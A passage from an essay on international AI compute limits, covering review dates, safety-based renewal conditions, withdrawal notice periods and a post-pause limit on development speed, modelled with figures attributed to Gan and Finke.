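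The special rule did include a precaution against rushed exports. It let an importing country limit Chinese exports to 7.5% above their earlier level (6% for wool), calculated from the first 12 of the 14 months before the country's request. Exports in the last two months therefore did not raise the limit.

The episode shows that ten years' notice and a staged schedule don't prevent a surge if the stages leave the binding limits in place. We can't tell from it how large the surge would have been if governments had released the binding quotas evenly. An AI schedule could fail in the same way if it began by permitting training that no leading developer wanted to do. To avoid this, each step would have to raise the limit on the largest runs or on whatever else was holding developers back.

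Restoring a limit would also be harder for AI than for clothing. Customs officers could stop the next shipment of trousers, but regulators can't recall a model that others have already copied.

### Review dates, safety conditions and renewal

A fixed end date is easy to verify, and many treaties have one, but Finke warns that developers who are confident a limit won't be renewed can use the remaining time to prepare. Lobbyists can also focus their efforts on the end date. A review well ahead of that date would let governments extend the limit before developers had prepared much, and the prospect of renewal gives each party a reason to keep complying.

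The review must happen while the agreement is still worth the inspections it requires. As compute grows, each country has less time to respond to a breakout by the other, and in Gan's example an agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the two countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify, it remains worthwhile until month 25.5. A review at month 12 would be early enough in either case, but one at month 24 would be too late without the safety research.

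Replacing a limit's expiry date with a safety condition makes it harder to time a stockpile. But companies that want the limit to end would try to meet the condition whether or not AI had become safe, and opponents of AI would have a reason to keep it from being met. Finke points out that the conditions that best capture the danger are also the hardest to check. Governments may disagree for years about whether researchers have solved alignment, while anyone can check whether a date has passed.

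One solution is a council of experts that decides when the limit may rise. Governments could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. They might reject its answer because they are more or less cautious than its members, or because they care more about unemployment. Alternatively, the council could judge progress on a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that an AI system can't produce certain harmful outputs. Progress on such a list is easier to check, but developers might solve every problem and still face a danger that nobody thought to list.

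Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. For AI, he recommends starting with a limit that lasts a fixed period, during which a new organisation would write the safety conditions for resuming development. When the period ended, those conditions would take effect instead of everyone being freed at once. If the organisation hadn't finished writing them, governments would have to extend the period or let the limit end without conditions.

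A rule that renews a limit by default would help when the limit would otherwise lapse through inaction. New START could not continue beyond 2026 without a new agreement, and it lapsed after the United States failed to reply formally to Putin's offer. With renewal by default, the same inaction would have kept its limits in force. The UN sanctions on Iran returned under a similar rule, which brought them back unless a vote stopped them. But renewal by default does not stop a government that is determined to leave, as Japan was when it gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty.

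Renewal by default can also keep a limit in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. A government that thinks it can't leave may refuse to join or may break the rules, so Finke would let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the members and started building, a member could leave in time to stay ahead of it.

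Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke reports that about 28% of a sample of 86 agreements have notice periods of four months or less, and the Washington Treaty required two years. The notice period would also favor the departing member, which could prepare before giving notice, as the Soviet Union secretly did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. It would be of little use unless inspections continued throughout.

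### Resuming at the earlier pace

Limiting the speed of development after a pause directly addresses the rush when the pause ends. Developers could resume work, but no faster than before the pause. Gan shows that a laboratory whose compute had kept growing during the pause would need only a small part of it to develop at that speed.

Let K(u) be the compute the laboratory would have had u months after the start without a pause, and let x be the share it would have spent on capability research. If it starts τ months late and compute grows at rate G, its total compute is larger by a factor of e^(Gτ). It can therefore reduce the research share to xe^(−Gτ) and still have as much research compute as it would have had at the same stage:

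xe^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x × K(u)

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and x is one half. After a six-month pause, the laboratory needs a quarter of its compute to repeat its earlier pace. After a year it needs an eighth, and after two years about 3%. At that pace, it reaches each level of capability late by exactly the length of the pause.

In this model, the speed limit is worth having only if the compute it frees makes AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing, repeating the earlier pace after a year's pause would leave the probability of catastrophe at almost 76%. That is slightly above the 75% without a pause, because the laboratory would operate its first model for a year longer. Catching up at full speed would give about 70% under Gan's assumptions.

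Gan's most cautious version puts all compute into safety research for a year, and then all the spare compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months, and would lose 13% of the services' value over five years.

A version with smaller losses for customers limits the initial safety work to 7.5 months. Afterwards, the laboratory spends 21% of its compute on capability research, 40% on safety and 39% on customers. This leaves a risk of 8% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Customers lose about 4% of the value over five years, but about half of the value in the first two years. Both versions depend on the assumption that what researchers learn from weak models still helps with much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge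 became useless, safety research would have to be considerably more productive to keep the risk equally low.

Regulators would find the rule harder to enforce than the equation suggests. Even at a fixed share, a company could speed up its research by buying more chips, so regulators would need to limit the amount of compute used for research as well as the share. They would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, since a company could label capability work as safety work to get around the limit.

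The speed limit also stops developers from catching up after a pause, so a developer that paused for a year would finish 12 months late instead of 5.2. A country could accept this delay only if its rivals had agreed to the same speed limit or were more than a year behind. After an international pause, inspections would therefore have to continue for as long as the speed limit applied, which is another 18 months in Gan's scenario.
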